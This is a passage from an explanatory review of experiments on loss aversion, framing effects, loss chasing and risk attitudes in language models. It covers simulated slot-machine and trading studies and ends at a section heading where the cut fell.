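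Lee and colleagues also tested all 32 combinations of five optional additions to the prompt. The additions were an instruction to the model to set its own target balance, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the size of the payout, and the 30% chance of winning. Each model played 50 games in every condition. The prompts showed the initial $100, the current balance and the earlier bets with their results, so the models could use the starting balance as a reference point.

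| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Average rounds, $10 bets | Average rounds, chosen bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

All six are small or low-cost models from 2024 and 2025, so stronger and newer models may behave differently.

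The table exaggerates the effect of letting a model choose its bet size. A model that bets $10 at a time has to lose at least ten bets to go bankrupt, and these models stopped after two to nine rounds on average. A model that can stake $100 can go bankrupt in the first round. About two-fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies came from a single large opening bet.

Lee and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison with the two GPT models and Gemini, using all five additions to the prompt. In some games the stake was fixed at $10, $30, $50 or $70, and in others the model could stake any amount up to the same limit. At every limit, models went bankrupt more often when they could choose their stake, by 7 to 45 percentage points on average. Some of this gap arose because the GPT models often declined to play when the fixed stake was large. But Gemini played every game at the $70 limit, and it went bankrupt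 in 62% of games with chosen stakes, compared with 20% of games with fixed stakes. This happened even though its chosen stakes were smaller on average ($47.90 against $64.50).

### Measuring loss chasing

Loss chasing means taking more risk after a loss to win the money back. Lee and colleagues measure it with the share of the balance that a model stakes, r = bet / balance. For each loss that a further bet follows, they calculate how much this share rises:

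rise after a loss = max(0, (r(next bet) − r(lost bet)) / r(lost bet))

The loss-chasing score is the average of these rises.

Suppose a model with $100 bets $20 and loses, leaving it with $80. If it bets $20 again, the share of its balance at stake rises by 25%, from 0.20 to 0.25, only because the balance fell. If it bets $30, the share rises by 87.5%, to 0.375. If it bets $10, the share falls and the formula gives zero.

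After a single loss, the share of their balance that models bet rose by 58% on average when they chose the bet size and by 10% when every bet was $10. The 10% rise comes entirely from the smaller balance, because a model that loses $10 out of $100 and bets another $10 raises its share by 11%. The smaller balance must also explain some of the 58% rise. A model that bets 37% of its balance, loses, and bets the same amount again would raise its share by about 58%.

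Counting decreases in the share of its balance that a model bets as zero raises the score further. A model that doubled this share after half of its losses and halved it after the other half would score 50%, even though it raised the share no more often than it lowered it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the effect of the shrinking balance and treat the score as a measure of exposure to risk after a loss. A more direct test of chasing would compare how often a model raised its dollar stake after a loss with how often it cut it.

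After a win, models also raised the share of their balance that they bet, by 28% on average. Unlike a loss, a win enlarges the balance, so a constant stake becomes a smaller share of it. The models therefore bet more money after at least some wins, and a wish to recover losses cannot fully explain their growing stakes.

### Betting again after a loss

A model that sets its own stake can pick the amount, change it later, and choose from a wide range. Lee and colleagues added these freedoms one at a time for Llama 3.1 8B.

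| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after the first loss | Average stake | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stake of $70 | 2% | 18% | $67.80 | 1.0 |
| Model picks one stake, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | 45% | $36.60 | 1.9 |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | $30.90 | 15.9 |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | $31.10 | 15.1 |

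The bankruptcy rate rose from 5% to 85% when the model could change its stake, even though its average stake fell. Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from what the model decides after a loss.

Most of the 85% could come from the model continuing to bet, even if it never raised its stakes. Someone who starts with $100, bets a third of it ($33.33) every round and never stops has a 34% chance of going bankrupt within three rounds and a 69% chance within fifteen, and will certainly go bankrupt eventually. This still leaves unexplained why Llama always bet again after its first loss when it could change its stake, but usually quit when it could not.

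A model might keep playing because it still compares its balance with the initial $100, has set itself a goal, misreads streaks of wins and losses, or imitates the gamblers in its training text.

### A reference point at the starting balance

Suppose a player has lost $20 and her reference point is still the $100 she started with. She can stop or stake $10 on a bet with a 30% chance of winning back the $20. Under the value function from the first section, stopping has a value of −31.41 and betting has a value of −31.42, so she is almost indifferent. Probability weighting makes her prefer the bet, because Tversky and Kahneman estimate that people treat a 70% chance of a loss as though it were about 59%. If her reference point has moved down to her current $80, the bet has a value of −7.76 and stopping has a value of zero, so she stops.

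A reference point left at $100 can therefore explain why a model that has lost money bets again. Some of the models' written reasoning supports this. With $70 left in another of Lee and colleagues' games, GPT-4o-mini cited "the need to recover from the previous loss" and aimed for $100. Lee and colleagues also searched the decisions that followed a loss for phrases such as "recover" and "win back". In five of the six models, these phrases were 5 to 18 percentage points more common when the model chose its bets. A model that wants to get back to $100 has kept its starting balance as its reference point and changed only its stated aim, although Lee and colleagues describe such models as resetting their reference point after a loss.

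But the starting balance cannot explain why the models began to play. Before the first bet, the balance and the reference point are both $100, and a $10 bet has the same value of −7.76 under the value function. Yet the models placed at least one bet in 82% to nearly 100% of the games where they chose their stakes.

Lee and colleagues also did not vary the starting balance alone. An experimenter could give a model $80 and tell it that it started with $60, $80 or $100, with no record of earlier bets. If the starting balance is the reference point, the model should be most willing to stake $10 when it started with $100 and is $20 behind. If it started with $60, it is $20 ahead, and stopping has a higher value than betting under the value function (13.96 against 13.02). If the model bets equally often in all three cases, the starting balance does not drive its betting.

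### Goals that rise during play

A goal above $100 could explain the first bet. Someone who starts with $100 and aims for $200 is $100 short of her reference point, and one win on a $50 stake would close the gap. Like the player who was $20 down, she would be nearly indifferent to the bet, because the result is the same for any shortfall when she stakes half of it.

Lee and colleagues tested how goals affect risk taking in a second game. In each round the model could leave with its money or invest in one of three gambles. In the version for Llama and Gemma, the safest gamble had a 50% chance of returning 1.8 times the stake and the riskiest had a 10% chance of returning nine times the stake, so both lost 10% of the stake on average. Each prompt included an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise reward, both or neither.

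| | No addition | Maximise reward | Set a goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games ending in bankruptcy, all six models | about 19% | about 19% | about 36% | about 36% |

Asking the model for a goal nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, while asking it to maximise its reward had no visible effect. The increase ranged from 33 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini to 0.3 in Gemma. Models with a goal also chose the riskiest gamble more often, in 38–42% of choices compared with 26–32% without one. These shares are unreliable because many GPT replies broke off before the model stated its decision, but the complete replies show a shift in the same direction.

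The models often raised their goals during play. When the prompt asked for a goal, they did so in 25% to 37% of games, counting only goals they stated outright. The rate was about zero in the other games, but there the models had little reason to state a goal at all. After reaching a balance of $200, GPT-4o-mini aimed for at least $500, to provide "a substantial buffer for future rounds". If a goal serves as a reference point, a model that raises its goal after reaching it is below its reference point again and has the same reason to gamble as before.

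A model without a reference point could also produce these results. On a $10 stake, a win on the riskiest gamble gains $80, while the safest gains $8 per win and loses $10 per loss. A model that cared only about its chance of reaching a distant target would choose the riskiest gamble, because many small bets at unfavourable odds tend to use up the balance first. Asking the model for a target also implies that it will play. In a test of single decisions on the slot machine, Gemma stopped in 64% of runs without this request and 6% with it, and its average stake rose from 5% to 22% of the balance.

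A better experiment would supply the target and vary its level. Suppose a model has $100 and the prompt sets its target at $80, $100 or $150. Whether the model uses the target as a reference point or only aims to reach it, it has no reason to bet when the target is $80 or $100. If it bets anyway, mentioning a target must itself encourage betting.

Results from the second game also limit what one can conclude from the slot machine. In the second game, letting models choose their stakes tended to prolong play but did not sharply raise the bankruptcy rate when the maximum stake stayed the same. Raising the maximum stake did sharply increase bankruptcy. With fixed stakes, the rate rose from 5.8% at $10 to 46.5% at $70.

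### Streaks, odds and imitation

Some models misread random results. Claude 3.5 Haiku took three losses in a row as a sign of "a potential cold streak", although every bet had the same chance of winning. Such beliefs can either reduce or increase betting, because a model that expects more losses has a reason to stop, while one that thinks a win is due has a reason to bet more. When the models could choose their stakes, phrases about patterns became more common in four of the six but less common in Gemini and Llama, the two that went bankrupt most often. A wish to recover losses therefore fits the results better than mistaken beliefs about streaks do.

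Giving models the odds reduced bankruptcy slightly. In four of the models, Lee and colleagues compared prompts that gave both the payout and the chance of winning with other prompts that had the same number of additions. Including both figures lowered the bankruptcy rate by about 5 to 8 percentage points. Even with both figures, 42% of games with four additions ended in bankruptcy. These models could have calculated that each bet loses money on average, but the prompt did not say that one round has no effect on the next, so they could still have bet as if streaks were real.

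Telling models the best strategy outright had a stronger effect. In another experiment at the $70 limit, Lee and colleagues told five models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once would maximise it. Across the five models, the gap in bankruptcy rates between chosen and fixed stakes narrowed from 22 to 8 percentage points.

| Model | Gap without the instruction | Gap with it |
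|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 points | 40 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 points | 2 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14 points | −1 point |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 points | 0 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 points | 0 points |

The instruction corrects a false belief about the odds, replaces whatever goal the model had, and names the right move. Most of these models will stop when told that stopping is best, but because the instruction does all three things at once, its success doesn't show why they had kept playing. Even with the instruction, Llama went bankrupt in 47% of the games with chosen stakes.

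To test whether models imitate betting they are shown, Lee and colleagues added an example game to the prompt, in which a player either bet cautiously or kept raising the stakes. The example with rising stakes increased Gemini's bankruptcy rate from 21% to 52% when Gemini could choose its bets. It made no clear difference in the other five comparisons involving commercial models, and almost none in Llama or Gemma. A bookkeeping error in the examples made raising the stakes look somewhat more profitable than it was, which may explain part of Gemini's increase.

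Lee and colleagues conclude that imitation explains little, but their test covers only copying from the prompt. A model could still have learned from novels, forums and clinical case reports how people tend to behave at slot machines, and the prompt opens by placing it in a casino. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a more direct manipulation, in which models read that most people in an earlier experiment were loss-averse, or that most were drawn to gains, before deciding whether to accept the same coin flips. Half of the prompts give the size of that experiment as 10,583 people and half as 43. The same design would work for the slot machine. If a model bets more when it reads that most players kept going after a loss, imitation is at least part of the cause.

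### Activations that change the stake

Lee and colleagues also studied the internal activations of Gemma and Llama. They first tried to predict each decision from the activations just before it, after removing what the balance and round number could already predict. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into many simpler features. On the slot machine, these features explained 17% of the remaining variation in the share staked for Gemma and 11% for Llama. For loss chasing, the figures were 6% and 11%. The activations therefore carry some information about risk taking, but too little to predict a single bet well.

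They then tried to change the bets using a direction built the same way as Walsh and Barkett's. It points from rounds where the stake was unusually small for the balance and round number to rounds where it was unusually large. Adding it to six consecutive layers raised the stakes in both models more than adding random directions of the same size did. Removing it lowered Gemma's average stake from 6.6% to 2.8% of its balance and Llama's from 21.1% to 15.9%. In Gemma, adding the direction had a stronger effect after a loss than after a win, and the effect was also stronger when the model was asked to set a goal.

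Lee and colleagues used a direction to predict the bets from sparse features, but steering the model along that direction did not change the bets. Similarly, Walsh and Barkett could read whether an account was open or settled but could not change the wager. Steering with a similar predictor built from Gemma's raw activations did change its bets, so the failure may come from the sparse features rather than from a general difference between reading a model and steering it.

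These results do not identify a reference point. The direction that worked separates large bets from small ones, and a model needs a signal like that whatever its reason for betting. A direction would be evidence of a reference point if it tracked how far the balance is from the initial $100, still tracked the distance from the initial sum when that sum changed, and altered the bets when an experimenter manipulated it.

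### Reacting only to the last result

A model can respond to its history without using a reference point. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people chose between the same two options 100 times. They didn't know the odds, but after each round they saw what both options would have paid.

In one task, option A always gave 0 points, while option B gave 1 point nine times in ten and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points. People chose B 71% of the time and the models 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how the prompt presented the history. Both usually chose B, but their choices from one round to the next were very different. After a loss of 10 points, the models nearly always avoided B for one round and then mostly went back to it. People reacted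 for much longer, and the rate at which they chose B rose and fell, peaking three rounds after the loss.

The models usually chose whichever option had paid more in the last round. Averaged over four tasks, this rule matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices and 67% of people's. The models followed it closely even when every prompt listed all the earlier results, which they could have used to work out each option's average.

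A model that follows this rule does not chase losses. After a bad result leaves it 10 points worse off, it takes the safe option, whereas a player trying to get back to her starting level would have a reason to keep gambling. GPT-4o mini avoided the risky option after a large loss in this experiment, but in Lee and colleagues' slot machine it bet again after its first loss in 81% of the games where it could choose its stake. Unlike the 100-round task, the slot machine showed a balance and the initial sum, and the game ended for good when the model stopped. Any of these differences could explain why the model behaved differently, and an experimenter could test them by adding them to the 100-round task one at a time.

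How often a model sees its results may also matter. With the value function from the first section, a coin flip that wins $20 or loses $10 has a value of −1.55, so a loss-averse person refuses it. If she will see only the combined result of two flips, the pair has a value of 2.36 and she accepts. People who check their results more often see more losses, so they take fewer risks that are good on average. Economists call this myopic loss aversion. It requires a reference point that moves to the new balance after every check.

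A master's thesis, *MYOPIC LOSS AVERSION (MLA) REVISITED*, repeated a classic 1997 experiment on this effect with people and with agents based on DeepSeek, and found it in both when feedback was frequent. This result fits a reference point that resets at each report, but it also fits Horowitz and Plonsky's rule, because an agent that sees every result has more occasions to retreat from a recent loss. Showing the agent the separate results of two flips, but only after the second, could help distinguish the two explanations. An agent following the rule would react to the second flip, while one that evaluates the pair as a whole should respond only to the total.

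### Selling winners and holding losers

An agent that uses the purchase price as its reference point could be cautious about a gain and willing to gamble on recovering a loss. It could therefore sell winners and hold losers, a pattern economists call the disposition effect.

Ouyang and Sui measured the size of this effect in their simulated markets. Agents were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to offer more shares than they tried to buy when the price was above their average purchase price. The difference shrank to between 1.6 and 3.3 points when the researchers accounted for the agents' price forecasts.

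Ouyang and Sui's measure of a gain has a flaw. Each agent began with four shares it had not bought, and they set the purchase price of those shares at 14, which was also the true value of a share. For an agent that had bought no more shares, being "in gain" just meant that the market price was above 14. The prompt gave the true value, so a sensible agent would sell at such a price whatever the purchase price. Setting the purchase price of the starting shares at 10 for some agents and 18 for others would separate being in gain from the market price being above the true value.

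*Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2025) considered more than one reference point. Someone who bought a share at $300 and saw it rise to $400 and then fall to $350 is $50 up from the purchase price and $50 down from the peak. In the simulated market, Llama 3.1 8B decided only whether to buy or sell, and fixed rules set the price and quantity of each order. The prompt included the agent's unrealised gain and the highest and lowest prices so far.

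In separate tests with one decision at a time, some models realized gains more readily than losses, and the risk they took varied with both the purchase price and the past high or low. A past peak does not depend on when an agent bought, so it can help separate a reaction to the price history from a reaction to the agent's own gains. But the peak can also affect the agent's forecast. An agent that sells near a record high may simply expect the price to fall.

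Losses might also affect whether an agent changes its strategy. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) compared simulated traders with strong and weak loss aversion. In all four models, the strongly loss-averse traders were more likely to keep their trading style after a loss, though the effect was weaker in DeepSeek. Keeping a style does not necessarily mean taking more risk, because the style may be cautious.

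### Agents that trade for users

Records of agents at work could show whether any of these habits persist outside experiments. The largest set of records comes from *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), which describes two systems that their own laboratory built. The first ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, and an agent based on Qwen3-235B traded each one. In the second, between June and August 2026, users created more than 500 agents that traded cryptocurrency futures, mostly in practice accounts with $10,000 of pretend money and live prices.

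In the second system, users set their agents' risk tolerance on a scale from 1 to 5. Each step up raised the agent's leverage, the size of its position relative to the money behind it, by an average of 0.425. Differences between individual agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage. Barton and colleagues report that nothing else they measured, including recent profits and losses, changed leverage to a comparable degree. Median leverage was 5 in both calm and volatile markets.

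This is some evidence against strong loss chasing, because an agent that chased losses would probably raise its leverage after losing. It is not conclusive, because Barton and colleagues don't separately estimate the effect of recent losses, and an agent could also chase a loss by putting more money into a position or holding it for longer. The gains and losses also weren't randomly assigned, so an agent that has just lost money may face a different market, or have a bolder user, than one that has just won.

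The same problem affects what looks like reluctance to sell at a loss. In the first system, 908 accounts bought a token called FEET on the day it launched. Of the 82 that still held it when Barton and colleagues checked, 89% were losing money. If a token's price falls, almost everyone who bought early and kept it will be losing money, whatever their reason for keeping it, so the 89% figure doesn't show whether the agents were waiting to get back to the price they paid.

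It is also unclear whether the agents sold their winners too soon. In the second system, 43% of the positions were up at least 3% at some point in the 24 hours after the agent opened them, yet about half of those ended in a loss. If the agents had been in a hurry to lock in gains, fewer of these positions should have ended that way. However, the median position in August lasted only about two hours, so some of the gains may have come after the agent had sold.

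Public contests between trading models offer less detail. In Alpha Arena, run by the company nof1, six models each traded $10,000 of real money. According to Barton and colleagues, the contest publishes profits and losses but not data on how each system worked.

None of these records isolates the effect of the reference point, because the purchase price, the agent's earlier results, the state of the market and the user's instructions all change together, and nobody varied one of them alone. The operator of such a platform could easily do so by randomly assigning agents with the same instructions and comparable positions to different displays: profit since purchase, profit since midnight, or only the current value. If agents whose display showed a loss on a position held it longer than agents with the same position but a different display, the displayed reference point would be the cause.

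## Whether the measured attitudes are stable preferences

A wording gap or a loss-aversion estimate helps predict an agent's behaviour only if it carries over from the test to other situations. Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish two requirements, stability and consistency. A model's choices are stable if irrelevant details, such as the order of the options, do not change them, and consistent if they show the same attitude to risk in different tasks. Instability is almost always a defect, but inconsistency may not be, because a user may want an agent to take fewer risks with a pension than with points in a game.

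### Naming the experiment

Models' training text contains many accounts of the disease problem, so a model that shows a framing effect may only be reproducing a famous result. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Joy Bose presents PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments redesigned to test whether models are doing this.

In the framing experiment, Bose gave gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the disease problem and a matching one about a fictional logistics failure. Half the prompts named the psychological effect under study, and the other half presented the same choice as routine work. Some prompts also began with a one-sentence persona. The agreeable persona "values group harmony highly", while the disagreeable one is skeptical and "comfortable disagreeing with others". The table gives the wording gap in percentage points, from about 160 answers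 for each wording.

| Story and prompt | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, unnamed | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Disease, named | 62 | 56 | −32 |
| Logistics, unnamed | 2 | 4 | −14 |
| Logistics, named | 79 | 54 | −46 |

When the prompt included neither the experiment's name nor a persona, the model took the sure option nearly every time under both wordings. When the prompt named the experiment, the model took the sure option in 99% of the disease problems with gain wording but only 38% with loss wording. That 61-point gap is larger than the 50 points Tversky and Kahneman found among students.

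The effect was larger in the invented story (79 points) than in the famous problem (62 points), the opposite of what we would expect if the model had memorised the famous percentages. Bose suggests that the model may instead have learned that framing experiments are supposed to produce a difference between gains and losses, and acted this out. There was only one story of each kind, so some other detail of the stories could also explain why the effects differed.

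The model's choices under the disagreeable persona are consistent with it acting out a known result. The persona's description doesn't mention risk, but when the prompt named the experiment, the model reversed the expected pattern and gambled more under gain wording than under loss wording. When the prompt did not name the experiment, adding the persona reduced sure choices from nearly all to about half under both wordings. It is hard to see how a sentence about disagreeing with people could do this by moving a reference point.

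Bose found a similar effect of naming in a test of conformity, in which scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line. The model never followed them when the prompt left the experiment unnamed, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named it. In some of those replies, it wrote down the correct length before giving the wrong answer. Naming did not affect every model this way, since two Llama models hardly ever conformed with or without the name.

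### No effect of money already spent

PsyAgentBench also tests for the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of the money already spent on it. Like the break-even effect, the sunk cost effect could come from a reference point that stays at the balance from before the project started.

Bose compared prompts with and without a sentence about earlier investment. People are about 35 percentage points more likely to continue when they read such a sentence. For gpt-oss-120B the difference was exactly zero in nine of the twelve combinations of story, name and persona, and less than 2 points in the other three.

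The prompts also stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective. The test therefore shows that mentioning past spending did not overturn clear advice to stop, but not what the model would do if continuing and stopping were about equally good. Naming the experiment made no difference here either, which counts against the view that this model acts out any textbook result it recognises. In the conformity test, however, the model gave answers that it had just written were wrong.

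### Large effects in unnamed tasks

Chandramouli and Gernand found wording gaps of 27 to 79 points in six models without naming the framing effect. There are several ways to reconcile their results with Bose's near-zero gap.

Their six models all answered directly, while gpt-oss-120B is a reasoning model, and reasoning seems to reduce the effect of wording in some tasks. Their prompt also mentioned a decision-making study, which may have acted as a weaker form of naming. Running their six models without that mention, and gpt-oss-120B with it, would show how much it matters.

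Bose's test may also have missed a real effect, since nearly unanimous answers can hide a large shift in the underlying probabilities, as they did with Jev. A test could reveal such a shift by making the sure option poor enough that the model sometimes gambles, then comparing the two wordings. So far, the near-zero gap shows that gpt-oss-120B strongly prefers a sure option when the averages are equal, but not that it ignores wording.

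### Rating gains and losses

Asking a model how it would feel about winning or losing money might seem a more direct way to find its value function. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to rate gains and losses between £0.20 and £12 on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The models also chose between sure amounts and coin flips over the same sums. Marks and Vollberg treat the ratings as text that a model produces when asked, and do not claim that models feel anything.

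When each amount appeared in a separate prompt, the models mostly rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at about +50, but losses of the same size at only about −26. Llama 3.1 70B showed this pattern only above about £2. The pattern also appeared in a version of Llama 3.1 405B that was trained on text but not further trained as an assistant, so it may come partly from human writing, in which positive words are more common than negative ones.

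The ratings also rose very little with the amount. Marks and Vollberg fitted curves like the value function in the first section, which has an exponent of 0.88, so that doubling a gain raises its value by 84%. The exponents for these models were between 0.01 and 0.37. At an exponent of 0.2, doubling a gain raises its rating by only 15%.

Marks and Vollberg then had GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rate the amounts either one at a time, with their earlier ratings in view, or all together in one list. They repeated the experiment with rises and falls in share prices.

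| How the model rated the amounts | Exponents, money | Exponents, share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Each in a separate prompt | about 0.16–0.20 | 0.26–0.43 |
| One at a time, earlier ratings in view | 0.34–0.56 | 0.52–0.68 |
| All together | 0.87–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |

The models' ratings came closer to a straight line when they could compare more amounts. When all the amounts were rated together, GPT-5 nano no longer responded more strongly to gains than to losses, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more strongly. A model shown only "£5" has no information about whether that is a large or a small amount on this scale, whereas a list running up to £12 provides it. Replying with a list may itself lead a model to spread its ratings evenly, but that cannot explain the middle row, where the model still rated one amount at a time.

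The same model can have a sharply bent curve or an almost straight one depending on how the question is asked, so neither curve can be a fixed value function that the model uses every time. This comparison covered only two models.

### Loss aversion in the same models' choices

The choices looked different from the separate ratings. Fitted values of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 in the nine assistant models, compared with 2.25 in Tversky and Kahneman's study and 1.96 in a recent meta-analysis of human studies. If value is proportional to money, a person with a λ of 2.25 will risk losing £10 only for an equal chance of winning more than £22.50. At a λ of 1.59 the win must be more than £15.90, and at 0.88 more than £8.80.

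Gemini 3 Flash rated gains and losses separately, but its choices between gambles did not follow those ratings. It rated small gains of up to £2 at about +38 on average and large losses at about −26, which would make an even chance of winning £1 or losing £8 a good bet. Yet it took at most 10% of the gambles that had a worse average outcome than the alternative. Marks and Vollberg also found that predicting choices from each model's own ratings was not reliably better than predicting them from the amounts of money. A rating can be easy to obtain and still have little to do with what the model chooses, as with the open-or-settled label that Walsh and Barkett could read inside Gemma.

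Marks and Vollberg warn against concluding that models have one set of values for feelings and another for decisions. A choice always presents at least two outcomes together, so it is more like rating amounts together than rating them separately. When outcomes are presented together, neither ratings nor choices differ much between gains and losses.

Five of the nine models chose the option with the better average nearly every time, which by itself produces a λ close to 1. When the averages were equal, most models preferred the sure option. λ means much less for the models whose choices were least regular. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, took 32% of the gambles with a better average and 23% of those with a worse one, and no formula fitted its choices well.

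Some sets of gambles cannot measure λ at all. Ge and colleagues point out that when every outcome is a loss, λ is impossible to separate from decisiveness, the tendency to pick the better option every time instead of just more often. In the usual formula, the chance of choosing option A over option B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × λ × d))

where β is decisiveness and d is the difference in value between A and B before loss aversion. Only the product of β and λ affects the result, so a λ of 2 with a β of 1 fits exactly as well as a λ of 1 with a β of 2. Gambles that mix gains with losses avoid this problem, and Marks and Vollberg included them.

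### Probabilities in words

Even with mixed gambles, a fitted λ can change sharply when the description of the odds changes. In *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave five small open-weight models 35 choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, 256 times each. They fitted prospect theory to the answers, then repeated the test with phrases such as "very likely" in place of percentages.

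To match phrases to numbers, Wang and colleagues had each model choose between a stated percentage chance of winning $100 and a chance described in words, and looked for the percentage at which it chose each equally often. The results varied widely between models. "Somewhat likely" matched 49% for Mistral 7B and 9% for Qwen2.5 7B. They therefore chose the phrases for each model separately, to keep the odds as close as possible to the original ones.

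| Model | λ, numbers | λ, safer gamble in words | λ, riskier gamble in words | λ, both in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 2.26 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.91 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 2.53 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.21 | 0.95 | 2.01 | 1.82 |

A poor fit explains Mistral 7B's values in the table better than a real shift from giving losses almost no weight when the safer gamble is in words to being about as loss-averse as a person when the riskier one is. The values 0.01 and 4.00 appear to be the limits that Wang and colleagues set for their search, so the true best fit may lie outside them or may not exist. They also count a fit as doubtful if its predictions are off by more than 20 percentage points on average, or if it improves too little on guessing. The 2.26 for Mistral 7B and the 2.01 for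 Qwen2.5 32B each fail one of these standards. For Qwen2.5 14B, the 2.19 and 2.53 pass both, but the original 1.91 fails both, so the size of the change is uncertain there too.

Errors in translating the phrases into numbers could also have affected the estimate of λ. Wang and colleagues matched each phrase to a number using chances of winning, then used the same number for losses. If a model takes "unlikely" to mean a smaller chance for a loss than for a win, the formula will give a lower estimate of loss aversion even though the model weighs money as before.

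The prompts told the models not to reason, because nearly all of them calculated the averages when allowed to. The prompts also showed up to 15 earlier decisions, which could have influenced later ones. The experiment is therefore a warning about quick answers from small, older models, and newer models may do better.

*Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, a correlation of 0.42 between loss aversion in risky choices and the loss aversion implied by how models traded a portfolio. But each measure still accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other.

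### Evidence for a lasting risk attitude

Other studies find more stability, mostly by comparing models with one another. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) measured the risk attitudes of 50 models in five ways, 100 times each. The models described their own attitude, rated it from 0 to 10, bet part of a sum on a risky asset, picked one of six gambles, and divided money between shares and government bonds. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that each model has a stable "risk persona".

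The paper's evidence for stable preferences is strongest when only the size of the stakes changes. In the task with shares and bonds, a model's rank at the original stakes accounted for 73% of the variation in ranks when the stakes were ten times higher, and 95% when they were a hundred times higher. In the other two investment tasks, the figures were between 45% and 64%. Models that called themselves risk-loving also tended to take more risk than those that called themselves risk-averse.

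One of the tasks cannot distinguish a risk-loving model from a risk-neutral one, because both would bet everything. Each dollar bet had a 67% chance of being lost and a 33% chance of winning $2.50, for an average profit of 15.5 cents. The tasks never describe the same outcomes both as gains and as losses, so a model could keep its rank in all of them and still have a wording gap of 60 points.

Every model's risk attitude can also change while their ranking stays stable. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average payoff of a gamble from $10 to $10 million, the share of that payoff that Claude Sonnet 5 would give up for certainty rose from about 10% to 24%. The share rose from about 5% to 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The four models stayed in roughly the same order, but a user who tested any of them with small sums would have overestimated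 how much risk it would take with large ones.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared less similar tasks. Six models steered a drone, judged how urgently patients needed care and invested money. In each task a model first rated the danger and then chose an action, so the researchers could separate how risky it judged a situation to be from how boldly it acted. Five of the six kept nearly the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. Even among the other five, how strongly a model reacted to an increase in danger varied from task to task.

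### Predicting choices from one wording to another

In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) tested whether what is learned about a model from some descriptions of a problem also holds for a new description of the same problem. They wrote 40 versions of each of seven economic problems, changing the story and style but not the payoffs. They used some versions to derive a simple rule linking a model's choices to the payoffs. They then applied this rule to a version they had left out and compared it with a rule derived directly from that version.

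Their measure runs from 0, when the two rules give the same pattern of predictions and choices, to 1. For four models from 2024 and 2025, it averaged 0.35 across all seven problems, but only 0.05 for choices between lotteries and about 0.5 for games about sharing and trust, where a new story can bring in different ideas of fairness. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average from 0.37 to 0.33. It helped much more with lotteries, but the measure rose slightly in one game about sharing money and clearly in another.

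This is encouraging for tests of risk, but the measure compares two rules with each other, so it can be low even if both predict badly. A model that always picks the safer lottery would also score close to 0, though we would learn little from its choices about how it weighs gains and losses.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offer a likely explanation for why lottery choices carry over so well when gain and loss wording has such large effects elsewhere. They had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and levels of risk. All twelve were risk-averse and ranked the investments consistently. But moving an investment to another place in the list, or adding one that was clearly worse, changed how strongly a model preferred one of the others. These changes affected choices only when the model was close to indifferent.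 A model that compares averages is close to indifferent in the disease problem, so a small effect of wording can decide its answer. The same effect would not change its choice in a lottery with a clearly better option.

Mikaelson and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion using realistic stories. When a low result had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing, changing the prompt barely changed the models' choices. When the story left unclear how much a low result mattered, the choices changed several times as much. A model's choices seem to be stable when the prompt points to a single decision rule, such as comparing averages or never risking the bridge closing.

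*When Do LLM Preferences Predict* (2026) found that models' preferences reliably predicted the advice they gave, but found no evidence that these preferences affected performance on complex tasks.

### A test with the missing controls

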